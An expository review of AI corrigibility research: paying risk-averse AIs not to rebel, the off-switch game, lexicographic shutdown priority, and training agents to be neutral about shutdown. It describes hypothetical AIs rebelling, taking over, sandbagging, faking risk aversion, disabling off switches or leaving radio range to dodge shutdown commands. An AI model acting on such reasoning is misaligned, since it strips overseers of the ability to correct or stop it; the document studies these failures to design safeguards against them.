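Now give the AI the CARA function with a = 0.01. A successful rebellion brings it enormous wealth, worth a utility of almost exactly 1, and a failed one leaves it with nothing. Rebelling therefore has an expected utility of 0.5. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay the promised amount x, and a 49 per cent chance that they will pay nothing. It cooperates if

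$$0.51\,(1-e^{-0.01x})>0.5,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad x>100\,\log 51\approx 393.2$$

An offer of $394 is enough. More generally, if p is the chance of payment and q is the chance that a rebellion succeeds, the offer has to exceed

$$\frac1a\log\frac{p}{p-q}$$

The table uses a = 0.01 and rounds up to the next dollar. The last column shows what a risk-neutral AI would demand at the same odds.

| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Chance of payment | Offer needed | Offer to a risk-neutral AI |
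|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50.1% | $622 | 99.8% of the universe |
| 50% | 51% | $394 | 98% |
| 50% | 90% | $82 | 56% |
| 90% | 95% | $295 | 95% |
| 97% | 95% | None is enough | None is enough |

The promise must be more likely to be kept than the rebellion is to succeed. If it is even slightly more likely, the payment needed is small. If the AI discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, $394 is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. For an AI that writes 100 tokens (roughly, word fragments) a second, Thornley and MacAskill put this at about a thousandth of what companies charged for their best models in 2026. They suggest paying far more than the minimum, because the estimates of a, p and q will be wrong. They would also pay every running copy separately, in case a copy doesn't care about money that goes to the others.

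#### How much aversion is enough

The necessary payment is proportional to 1/a. If a is 10,000 times smaller, at 0.000001, the same odds require about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. That might still be a bargain for an AI that can do the work of many experts. This AI would seem almost indifferent to risk when the stakes are small, since it values a coin flip that pays $2,001 or nothing at about $1,000. A test with small prizes could therefore miss an aversion strong enough to prevent a rebellion.

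If a is too large, the AI misbehaves in a different way. Suppose it can steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of getting away with it, or cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394. At a = 0.01, theft is worth 0.094 and cooperation 0.50, so it cooperates. But as a rises, $10 becomes worth nearly as much as any larger sum, and the AI cares only about the odds. It steals once a exceeds about 0.072. Offering more money then doesn't help, because a payment with a 51 per cent chance can never be worth more than 0.51. People would have to make the payment more credible or the theft more likely to fail.

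### An AI that values its own continuation

Thornley and MacAskill discuss survival only as a means to an AI's other goals. In their view, instrumental self-preservation gives a misaligned AI a reason to perform well in training, and payment would give it a similar reason after training. Their formula can be extended to an AI that values survival for its own sake, and the result depends on where the survival term goes.

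Suppose the AI's utility is 1 − e^(−aw), plus a separate bonus s if it stays in operation. Its principal plans to switch it off when the job ends, so it stays in operation only if it rebels and wins. If rebelling has a 50 per cent chance of success, it is now worth 0.5(1 + s). If the AI is 51 per cent sure of being paid for cooperating, then cooperating is worth at most 0.51. No payment is then large enough to make it cooperate if s is above 0.02. If it were 95 per cent sure of being paid, a large payment could be enough only for s below 0.9.

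The principal could instead promise continued operation along with the payment. Suppose s = 1 and the principal has a 51 per cent chance of keeping the whole promise. The AI then cooperates for about $324, less than it would want without the promise of continued operation. But doing so gives up the option of switching the AI off, which may be the option the principal most needs.

Now suppose the AI values continued operation as if it were some amount of money, and the curve applies to the total. Winning still brings a utility of about 1, and failing still brings 0, so the price returns to $394 even if the principal switches the AI off after paying. Money can replace survival because both count towards the same limit. A designer who wants both a survival term and risk aversion should therefore apply the curve to the sum of money and the survival term, instead of adding an uncurved survival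 bonus afterwards.

None of this helps with an agent whose only goal is to keep running, since it has no use for money except to buy more running time. If it cares only whether it is still running at some future time, the two-line result applies, and training it to be risk-averse changes nothing because it still takes whichever option gives it the better chance of surviving until then.

### Objections to the proposal

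#### The AI could wait

No payment will deter an AI from rebelling if it is nearly certain to win. A risk-averse AI might therefore behave well while it is weak and rebel once it is strong, and people would lose the warning of a failed early rebellion. A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised this concern, and the reply was that paying an AI to give compelling evidence of its misalignment would provide a similar warning without the damage.

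Waiting is also a gamble for the AI. It may expect a 99 per cent chance of success next year, but only a 70 per cent chance that nobody retrains it before then, so its overall chance of success is about 69 per cent. If it is 90 per cent sure of being paid for a confession today, about $147 is enough to make it prefer confessing to waiting. Thornley and MacAskill would use the period before AIs become that powerful to pay for confessions, and for research on aligning later AIs.

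If the AI has not yet spent its money, the risk of losing it could deter a rebellion for longer. For an AI that would lose $1,000 by failing, rebellion is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 99.995 per cent. Once the AI has spent the money on paperclips, nobody can take that benefit away, so only wages still to be paid can deter it.

This is a fair reply for AIs that are strong but not certain to win. It does not protect against an AI that goes from harmless to unbeatable before anyone makes it an offer. A confession in a laboratory may also persuade fewer people than an actual takeover attempt would.

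#### It could side with whoever looks likely to win

If a few hundred dollars can buy an AI's cooperation, a thief, a hostile government or another AI could buy it too. Thornley and MacAskill answer that a risk-averse AI gives more weight to an offer's credibility than to its size. If the AI thinks it has a 51 per cent chance of receiving $394 from its principal and at most a 50 per cent chance of receiving what an outsider offers, it will choose the principal's offer even if the outsider promises the whole universe. The AI also has reason to suspect that the outsider's offer is a test.

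The same arithmetic works against a principal who seems less reliable than an outsider. If the AI were 99 per cent sure that an outsider would pay, the outsider could outbid that $394 with about $71. Even if the principal offered $1,000 and the AI were 95 per cent sure of getting it, the outsider would need to offer only about $321. The principal's advantage depends entirely on the AI trusting the principal more than anyone else. A long record of paying would help, but the AI might stop relying on that record if it thought the principal was about to lose control of the money.

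#### Caution could make it useless

A principal may want an AI to take good risks with the principal's resources. Thornley and MacAskill compare the AI to a hedge-fund trader who is careful with their own money but whose bonus encourages them to take risks with the fund's. Their mathematics for training also gives a suitable pay scale. Suppose the sampling robot starts with nothing and earns

$$P=\frac1a\log\frac{1}{1-kG}$$

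for G samples, where k is small enough to keep kG below 1. Its utility is then exactly kG, so it maximises the average number of samples. With a = 0.01 and k = 0.001, 400 samples earn $51 and 900 earn $230. Offered a sure 400 samples or an even chance of 900 or none, the robot takes the gamble, as a risk-neutral principal would wish. The principal has to measure G correctly, of course, and the wage for the last few samples becomes very steep.

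Payment might even stop a misaligned AI from underperforming on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Suppose that doing a piece of safety research honestly would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50 to 49 per cent. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2 per cent of the universe in compensation, while the CARA agent would want about $2. If nobody can yet judge the research, people could promise to pay once they can, or audit parts of it in depth.

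Some evidence suggests that caution spreads to tasks where it isn't wanted. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. The caution persisted even when prompts discouraged it, and it affected the models' economic forecasts. This suggests that a model may not keep its attitude to its own resources separate from its advice about other people's. It doesn't refute the hedge-fund comparison, because nobody was paying the models to be less cautious.

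#### It could disobey to avoid a catastrophe

The CARA function has an upper limit but no lower one. With a = 0.01, a loss equivalent to $2,000 has a utility of about −485 million. An AI with these preferences would refuse an almost certain gain of any size to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of such a loss. So it might try to make itself safe by taking over.

Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI values softening a catastrophe almost as much as preventing it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, which a successful rebellion would prevent and a payment of $394 would soften. With the earlier odds, rebelling leaves a 10 per cent chance of an unsoftened catastrophe, and cooperating leaves a 9.8 per cent chance. Cooperating also leaves some chance of a softened catastrophe, but that is only about a fiftieth as bad on this scale, so the AI still narrowly prefers to cooperate.

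Such a fear can be harder to reconcile with following instructions. If the AI is 90 per cent sure that it will be able to spend its payment even in a catastrophe, it will obey an instruction that multiplies the risk of catastrophe by about 10, but not one that multiplies it by 1,000. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against giving a CARA agent the goal of maximising human welfare without constraints. The goal of following instructions suits such an agent better, because the agent would then regard a serious act of disobedience as a catastrophe.

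If an AI's objective is survival, the catastrophe might be its own deletion. The reply then depends on whether money can offset any of that loss, and it may not if the AI's only objective is to keep running.

#### It could reason its way out

Preferring a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe looks foolish, so a sophisticated AI might reason its way out of that preference. A common argument against risk aversion is that a gamble becomes safer with repetition. Take a coin flip that wins $200 or loses $100. A single flip has an even chance of losing money, but 100 flips win $5,000 on average and have less than a one in a thousand chance of losing money overall. Many cautious people who refuse a single flip would accept 100, and might then wonder why they refuse each one.

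A CARA agent never faces this conflict. When gambles are independent, the average of e^(−aX) for their combined outcome is the product of the averages for each gamble, so the sure amount the agent values the same as 100 flips is exactly 100 times the amount for one. At a = 0.01, one flip is as bad as losing about $35.50 and 100 flips are as bad as losing about $3,550, so the agent refuses both. The same holds if 100 copies of the agent each face one flip. Because the agent maximises expected utility, it also has none of the circular preferences that Omohundro described.

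So the agent has no inconsistency to repair, which is a good answer to the worry as stated. But it assumes that the AI really has CARA preferences. A paperclip maximiser that had only picked up a habit of choosing safe bets would have an excellent reason to drop it. Thornley and MacAskill argue that such an AI is unlikely, because an AI that is risk-neutral about paperclips, knows what money can buy and acts sensibly will be risk-neutral about money. Training it to be risk-averse about money has to change its goal, its beliefs or its good sense. Damage to its beliefs or good sense would hurt its performance elsewhere, so they conjecture that the goal changes. The AI might instead learn to be careful only in situations that resemble its training.

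### From small stakes to astronomical ones

Trainers can't safely offer an AI the world as a prize, so they have to use small prizes and hope that the AI's attitude to risk carries over to large ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether it does in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They trained the model on hypothetical choices with prizes of up to $100, then asked it about prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. In each question about these larger prizes, a "cooperate" option offered a smaller prize with higher probability, and a "rebel" option offered a vast prize with lower probability.

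They compared several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from questions with worked answers that followed the CARA function with a = 0.01. Tie training replaced some of those questions with ones in which two or more options had exactly equal expected utility. Direct preference optimisation used pairs of answers to train the model to favour the one that followed the CARA function. Activation steering left the model's weights unchanged and added a fixed pattern to its internal activity as it answered.

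| Method | Rate of choosing "cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---:|
| No training | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 70% |
| Tie training | About 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 52% |
| Activation steering | 39% |

The workshop abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives somewhat different rates (65, 67 and 46 per cent for the three training methods) and reports that steering performed poorly on Qwen. Both versions report similar effects in other models.

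Going from 2 to 70 per cent over such a distance is impressive, but Zhang and colleagues don't consider it reliable enough for a failsafe. At a 70 per cent rate, an AI with ten independent opportunities to rebel would turn them all down less than 3 per cent of the time.

The task may also be simpler than the range of prizes suggests. At a = 0.01, a few hundred dollars brings the AI close to its maximum utility, so at very high stakes the correct answer is usually the option with the smallest chance of a bad result. One question in the same benchmark offers a choice between an 86 per cent chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78 per cent chance of gaining $890,000, with a loss of $70,000 if either gamble fails. The CARA agent picks the first, giving up more than $660,000 in expected value to cut the chance of loss from 22 to 14 per cent. A model could get this right by picking the smaller chance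 of loss and ignoring the dollar amounts. That rule would be good enough for the choice between cooperating and rebelling, but it would be a poor guide to the $10 theft.

#### Describing a character instead of giving examples

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to avoid teaching a model the format of the test. They wrote short descriptions of a character who is "risk-averse, not timid" and gave one to a frozen copy of the model. A second copy answered open-ended questions about decisions, and training moved its answers towards what the first copy would have said. They used 12 descriptions and four Qwen and Gemma models of 9 to 31 billion parameters.

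On the original benchmark, character training did about as well as the methods of Zhang and colleagues. Differences appeared when Dhoot and colleagues changed the format, for instance by replacing numbers with words such as "likely" or making the model act through a software tool. On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions chose correctly 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained on the benchmark's own questions. Picking the best of 12 descriptions inflates the character-trained figures, but hardly enough to explain the gap. On the Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better.

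When asked to divide a budget instead of choosing from a menu of options, the models trained on examples often put all of it into the gamble. They had learned to be careful on one kind of question but not on another that called for the same attitude. After character training, the larger Gemma model was instead too cautious on every question close to the point of indifference.

All these experiments used hypothetical choices. Thornley and MacAskill propose paying AIs real money during ordinary training, by a rule like the robot's pay scale. If the AI's utility from pay rises in step with its reward, training it to earn more reward also trains it to make CARA choices about money, and the trainer doesn't need to know the probability of any outcome. The AI learns nothing about risk from a task that can only succeed or fail, for the same reason that risk aversion makes no difference when the only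 outcomes are alive and dead. Thornley and MacAskill suggest letting the AI bet on its own success to create more possible outcomes.

An AI that already wanted vast resources could pass any of this training by pretending to be risk-averse. Thornley and MacAskill accept this danger but hope that an AI will become risk-averse before it understands its situation well enough to pretend. They cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. This is evidence that an AI can learn the behaviour quickly, but not that it would keep the behaviour if it had a strong reason to abandon it.

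#### What current models do without this training

Newer models seem to be moving towards risk neutrality. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a coin flip for 20 tokens in a game and a sure amount that ranged from 5 to 15. GPT-4.1 valued the flip at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The researchers count 9.49 as perfect neutrality, because a risk-neutral model that takes the sure 10 when the options are tied switches between 9 and 10. They think the trend is simply due to newer models being more likely to calculate the expected value. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose, so greater capability doesn't inevitably lead to neutrality.

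This doesn't contradict Ouyang and colleagues, who studied the effect of alignment training, not the change between generations. But it means a company can't count on getting the right degree of risk aversion by accident. Mikaelson and colleagues tested only lotteries with even odds, and they warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict how it acts as an agent.

Training for risk aversion can also change other attitudes. Dhoot and colleagues found that all four of their models had a stronger preference for immediate rewards after the training, which matters for an agent that is supposed to value its future wages over a quick theft. They also gave the models questions designed to measure "survival instinct", and after the training the scores rose in some models and fell in others.

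## Making the agent uncertain about its goal or neutral about shutdown

Risk aversion changes how much an agent values additional money but leaves it certain about its goal. An agent uncertain about its goal has a different reason to cooperate with shutdown, because the person switching it off may know something about that goal. Other proposals have the agent put a shutdown command ahead of its task, ignore how long it will run, or pursue shutdown as its goal.

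### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot whose objective is whatever a particular person values, though it doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the person, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell the person its plan and wait, giving the person a chance to switch it off.

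Suppose the sampling robot is deciding whether to dig up a sandbank. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that its principal would value the result at 10, and a 40 per cent chance that the value would be −10 because birds nest there. Digging at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If the robot defers and the principal knows whether birds nest there, the principal allows the good dig and stops the bad one, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10, or 6.

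The robot gains those extra 4 points only because the principal's decision depends on the value of the dig. If the principal switched it off at random 40 per cent of the time, deferring would be worth 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, and the robot would do better to dig. Doubt makes no difference to a robot that can't learn anything more about its goal, because it would treat the dig as worth the average, 2, and go ahead.

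Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the incentive to defer as

$$\Delta=\mathbb E[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb E[U],\,0\}$$

where U is the action's value to the person and π(U) is the probability that the person lets it go ahead. They prove that Δ is never negative if the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones. It is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either.

#### Adding a survival bonus

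Now suppose the robot also gets a bonus b for staying on, and the principal ignores this bonus when deciding. Digging at once bypasses the principal and earns the bonus for certain, so it is worth 2 + b. Deferring earns the bonus only when the principal lets the robot dig, so it is worth 6 + 0.6b.

| Bonus b | Dig at once | Defer | Choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | Defer |
| 5 | 7 | 9 | Defer |
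| 10 | 12 | 12 | Indifferent |
| 15 | 17 | 15 | Dig at once |

The limit of 10 doesn't depend on how likely the harm is. With a 4 per cent chance of harm instead of 40, the robot would gain less by deferring, but it would also be less likely to lose its bonus, and the limit would still be 10. In general, a robot that would otherwise act defers to a well-informed person only if

$$b<\mathbb E[-U\mid U<0]$$

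The right-hand side is the average harm in the cases where the person would use the switch. A robot with a bonus of 5 therefore lets the person prevent a loss of 10 but not a loss of 3.

#### The cost of asking

Deferring takes up the principal's time, but if each question lowers the payoff by 1, deferring on the sandbank is still worth 5, well above 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot is most valuable to its user when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Making it less certain than that can strengthen its incentive to defer, but they show that this reduces its value, and that demanding a stronger incentive reduces that value more when the robot has more actions to choose from. For example, suppose the principal's rough instructions point to the better of two sites 80 per cent of the time. A robot that ignores them will propose the better site only half the time. The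 principal can veto a bad proposal, but that doesn't make the robot propose the good one.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the principal makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the dig is good or bad. Without a bonus, deferring is then worth 6 − 10e. The principal's mistakes also mean that a smaller bonus is enough to make the robot stop deferring.

| Chance of a mistake | Value of deferring, without a bonus | Bonus at which deference ends |
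|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 6 | 10 |
| 10% | 5 | 7.1 |
| 20% | 4 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 3 | 2.2 |
| 40% | 2 | 0 |

Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the robot judges its principal's competence using its own model of the principal. If that model is wrong, the robot may refuse to let a competent engineer switch it off.

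They also consider a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive to defer is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

Here π′ measures how sharply the person's willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and a correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person's knowledge, which increases with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the loss that corrections would cause if they were random.

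### When the agent's doubt runs out

σ shrinks as the robot learns what its principal values. The next table uses the formula for a principal who never errs and an action with an expected value of 2.

| Robot's standard deviation | Incentive to defer, without a bonus | Bonus at which deference ends |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 3.07 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.37 |

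A robot with a bonus of 1 defers in the first three rows and bypasses the principal in the last. Its bonus stays the same throughout, so a designer who tested it early in its working life would have seen it defer. Without a bonus, a robot that knows U exactly is indifferent between deferring to a perfect principal and choosing the right action itself. If there is any chance that the principal will make a mistake, the robot prefers to decide for itself.

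Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information about the objective. If there were another source, the robot might disable its switch while still uncertain, consult that source and then decide. Suppose it could learn about the birds from the principal's records, and that doing so reduced its payoff by 1. This plan is worth 5, so without a bonus the robot prefers it to deferring if the principal errs more than 10 per cent of the time. With a bonus, the plan is worth 5 + b, because the robot stays on whatever it learns. Even if the principal never errs, the plan then beats deferring once b exceeds 2.5 instead of 10.

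Once an agent has learned everything it expects to learn from people, its uncertainty about its goal gives it no further reason to let them correct it. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. It is harmless if the agent has learned the right goal, but people most need to be able to shut the agent down when it has learned the wrong one.

#### Confidence in the wrong goal

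*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove a robot's incentive to defer to a person. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In the paper's first example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which and can advise the robot. But with a 10 per cent chance, a sign error makes the robot read the −50 as +54. The faulty robot then expects the risky action to be better in either case, so it ignores the advice. The disaster occurs in 5 per cent of games and lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the person could otherwise gain. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it.

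Suppose instead that the programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown command. The person can then tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it heads for the risky one, which brings an average of 0.9. But if a second route to the risky action bypasses the switch, a faulty robot will take it.

Carey tries two repairs. The first gives the robot a large reward for shutting down, but the robot then shuts down even when it is working correctly, so the person gains nothing. The second, called utility indifference, gives the robot as much reward for shutting down as it would expect from carrying on. Trivial differences then determine whether the robot avoids the off switch. If avoiding the switch slightly reduces its reward, the robot stays within reach. If avoiding it brings a slight gain, perhaps because the robot can reuse the switch's parts, the robot avoids it. The robot would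 also avoid the switch if it received a survival bonus that the designer forgot to include in the shutdown reward.

Carey's examples show that the off-switch theorem doesn't protect against such errors, because it assumes that the robot interprets evidence about the person's values correctly. The examples don't show how often the errors occur. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that an agent uncertain about its goal meets their standard for shutdown under four conditions, including that the agent knows what the person has observed and that the person never requests a needless shutdown. Carey argues that the switch should work even if only one small, verified part of the program is correct, because people install it for cases where their other assurances have failed.

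#### Doubt that evidence can't remove

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues for uncertain objectives on other grounds. Ethicists have proved that no formal rule for comparing outcomes for a population can satisfy certain sets of strong moral intuitions all at once. Eckersley derives minimum amounts of uncertainty from these impossibility theorems. For example, if four principles can't all be true, their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1, so at least one principle has at least a 25 per cent chance of being false. He concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as medical decision support and autonomous weapons, should not use objective functions in the strict mathematical sense.

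This doubt would remain even after the agent had learned everything about its principal's behaviour. But it is a weaker reason to defer than the doubt in the off-switch game, because the principal can't resolve it either. It also doesn't counteract a survival term that appears in every objective the agent considers possible, because the agent gets the bonus for staying on, whichever objective is right.

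### Putting the shutdown command first

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) rebuilds the off-switch game as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends the other a message. The person sends the robot a list of their choices between pairs of options. The robot uses the list to estimate the person's utility function and how uncertain each estimate is, and then proposes a change to the current plan. It can make the change, do nothing or defer to the person. The person makes random mistakes when two options are nearly equal. An earlier version, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg and colleagues, 2017), treated an irrational person as someone who minimises their own utility, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unrealistic.

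The results agree with those of the original game. If the person chooses rationally, the robot never does worse by deferring. If the person makes mistakes, the robot defers only if it represents its own uncertainty, and even then not always. In 1,000 simulated games, each with 30 noisy choices as the message, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred, while robots that used any of three methods to estimate their uncertainty sometimes did.

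Benavoli and colleagues also find that if messages carry a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty will bypass even a perfectly rational person. They advise people who value their supervisory role not to penalise the robot for asking. A company that trains an agent to interrupt its users less may be imposing such a penalty.

#### Options that a person can't compare

Suppose the principal cares about both samples and nesting birds, and has no fixed way of trading one off against the other. If the robot asks the principal to choose between a site with more samples and a site with fewer disturbed nests, the principal may choose the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday. A robot that assumes the principal has a single utility function will treat the change as a mistake. It will then lower its estimate of the principal's competence and have less reason to defer.

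Benavoli and colleagues would let the person answer that the options are incomparable, and have the robot learn several utility functions at once. Preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked are called incomplete. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the usual training data for language models come from people who had to pick the better of two answers, so the data contain this error from the start. Several utility functions are harder to learn than one, so the researchers expect the robot to ask more often.

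#### Why the command can't have a price

In their version of the shutdown problem, each option combines a task x with a choice a, which is 1 if the robot shuts down and 0 if it stays on. The person's command a* is coded the same way. If v(x) is the value of the task and following the command earns γ, the robot's utility is

$$v(x)+\gamma\,\mathbf 1[a=a^*]$$

The robot obeys only if γ is larger than anything it could gain on the task by disobeying. Suppose γ is 25 and evading shutdown lets the robot finish jobs worth 10 each. It obeys with two jobs left, but evades with three. Enough jobs will outweigh any finite γ. Making γ infinite doesn't work either, because infinity plus 10 is no more than infinity plus 5, so the robot could no longer tell a good task from a bad one.

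Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a pair of numbers in place of a sum:

$$\big(\mathbf 1[a=a^*],\;v(x)\big)$$

The robot compares the first numbers and looks at the second only if the first are equal. This is called a lexicographic utility because dictionaries order words the same way, by first letter and then by second. It is "non-Archimedean" because no number of small gains on the task can outweigh one act of obedience. They recommend building in the first number and learning only v from people's choices. If the training data didn't record whether the person had asked for shutdown, the robot would learn to prefer always shutting down or always staying on, depending on which was more common in the data.

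Adding a survival bonus to the second number can't make the robot disobey a command it has received, however large the bonus is. In the additive version, γ would have to be large enough to outweigh the bonus as well as the task.

But the model starts with the command already given, and a robot in the field can affect whether it receives one. If only received commands count, the robot would rather drive out of radio range and finish its work than receive a command and stop, because its record of obedience is perfect either way. A survival bonus strengthens this preference. If the designer instead counts a missed command as disobedience, the first number becomes a probability of obeying. The robot must then choose a site with 99.99 per cent radio reliability over one with 99.9 per cent, even if the second has a thousand times as many samples.

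Benavoli and colleagues recognise this difficulty with rules such as "do not kill", which could stop a robot from ever driving a car because every journey carries some chance of a fatal accident. They argue that a shutdown command is clearer and its consequences are easier to manage, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. That makes it a good candidate for strict priority when the channel for sending it is reliable, but a robot in a river delta may not have a reliable channel.

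### No preference about how long it runs

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes leaving the agent certain about its task but training it to have Preferences Only between Same-length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory ends at shutdown. For example, the agent prefers 40 samples in 20 days to 38 in 20 days, but has no preference between 40 in 20 days and 20 in 10 days.

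Lacking a preference between two options is different from being indifferent between them. If the robot were indifferent between the 10-day and 20-day runs, one extra sample in the longer run would make it prefer that run. Carey found this weakness in utility indifference. A robot that lacks a preference between the runs still lacks one after the extra sample.

Thornley proves that an agent that satisfies POST and some other conditions maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. Suppose the robot can leave its off switch alone or give up two samples to disable it.

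| Action | Samples in a 10-day run | Samples in a 20-day run | Chance of the 20-day run | Expected samples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave the switch alone | 20 | 40 | 50% | 30 |
| Disable the switch | 18 | 38 | 90% | 36 |

An ordinary agent disables the switch because doing so raises its expected value from 30 to 36. An agent that ignores the probability of each length leaves the switch alone, because disabling it lowers the value from 20 to 18 at one length and from 40 to 38 at the other.

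A survival term of λ a day adds 10λ to both figures for the 10-day run and 20λ to both figures for the 20-day run. It therefore cancels out of every comparison the agent makes, however large λ is. This is true only if the term depends only on the length of the run. A reward for a full battery or for each extra copy can differ between runs of the same length, so it would still affect the agent's choices.

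The agent also has no reason to keep its off switch working. If driving out of radio range brought it one more sample in a run of either length, it would do so. Training removes its reason to give up samples to resist shutdown, but the designer still has to make sure that resisting doesn't gain it samples.

#### Floods and shutdown

If a flood counts as the end of a trajectory, a robot that is neutral about trajectory length has no reason to avoid floods. It goes to the marsh because the marsh yields more samples than the ridge for any given length, even though the ridge has the higher expected discounted total.

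The designer could avoid this by measuring each run's length up to the principal's shutdown and counting the days after a flood as days without samples. In a 100-day run, the ridge then yields an average of 127 samples and the marsh 40. A survival term that counts only days in working order no longer cancels out completely. It gives the robot another reason to avoid the marsh, because floods leave fewer working days in a run of fixed length, but still no reason to delay shutdown. This may be what a designer wanted from a survival term. The method works only if the training program classifies every ending correctly, including one where the principal uses a flood barrier to stop the robot.

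#### Training experiments

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in grids where they collected coins and could change how long a game lasted. Their method, DReST, reduces the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. If each repeat multiplied the reward by 0.9, an agent that always chose the longer game would earn 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, while one that varied its choice would lose less. An agent that can't remember its earlier choices does best by choosing at random.

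The researchers score a policy π on two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of the game's length L:

$$-\sum_l P(L=l\mid\pi)\,\log_2 P(L=l\mid\pi)$$

With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split and about 0.47 for a split of 90 to 10. Usefulness compares the coins C that the agent collects with the most that any policy could be expected to collect in a game of the same length:

$$\sum_l P(L=l\mid\pi)\,\frac{\mathbb E_\pi[C\mid L=l]}{\mathbb E_{\pi_l^*}[C\mid L=l]}$$

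where π*_l is the best policy for length l. The simple agents learned to score well on both.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural-network agents and two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neural-network agents scored 11 or 18 per cent higher on Usefulness than conventionally trained ones, depending on the learning algorithm, and the language models scored close to the maximum. The researchers then gave the language models a kind of choice that hadn't appeared in training, in which they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened.

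| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the most likely choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The first row matters more than the second for a model that picks its answers at random according to these probabilities, even though the second looks like an almost complete success. At 0.30, as with the 70 per cent cooperation rate in the risk-aversion experiments, a model with ten independent opportunities would almost certainly pay at least once. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes the results as early evidence, which seems right, because the training carried over to a new kind of question but not reliably enough to protect a real off switch.

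#### What neutrality costs

The Usefulness scores also leave out a loss, because they compare the agent only with others that ran for the same length of time. Thorstad gives an example in which a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. Suppose the agent can collect one coin in the short game and ten in the long one. A conventional agent presses the button and collects ten, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 5.5. Both get a perfect Usefulness score. The loss has no upper limit, since the long game could contain any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness.

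Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. Someone who reasons this way ignores how not paying affects his chance of going to jail, just as the agent ignores how its actions affect how long it runs.

The comparison is fair, but the agent also doesn't resist shutdown because it ignores that effect. A principal who knows about the ten coins can let the agent run longer. The drawback is greatest in jobs where only the agent can tell that more time would help, because it has no reason to give anything up for an extension.

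### Shutdown as the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down, with its task as a secondary goal. Martin, Everitt and Hutter had discussed a related idea, as had the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson. The AI would work on its task only because it couldn't reach the off switch. If it became capable enough to reach the switch, it would shut itself down, and the people in charge would learn that it was more capable than they had thought. In another version, the AI's only goal is shutdown, and people promise to shut it down if it does its task well. This resembles paying an AI to cooperate, but with shutdown in place of money.

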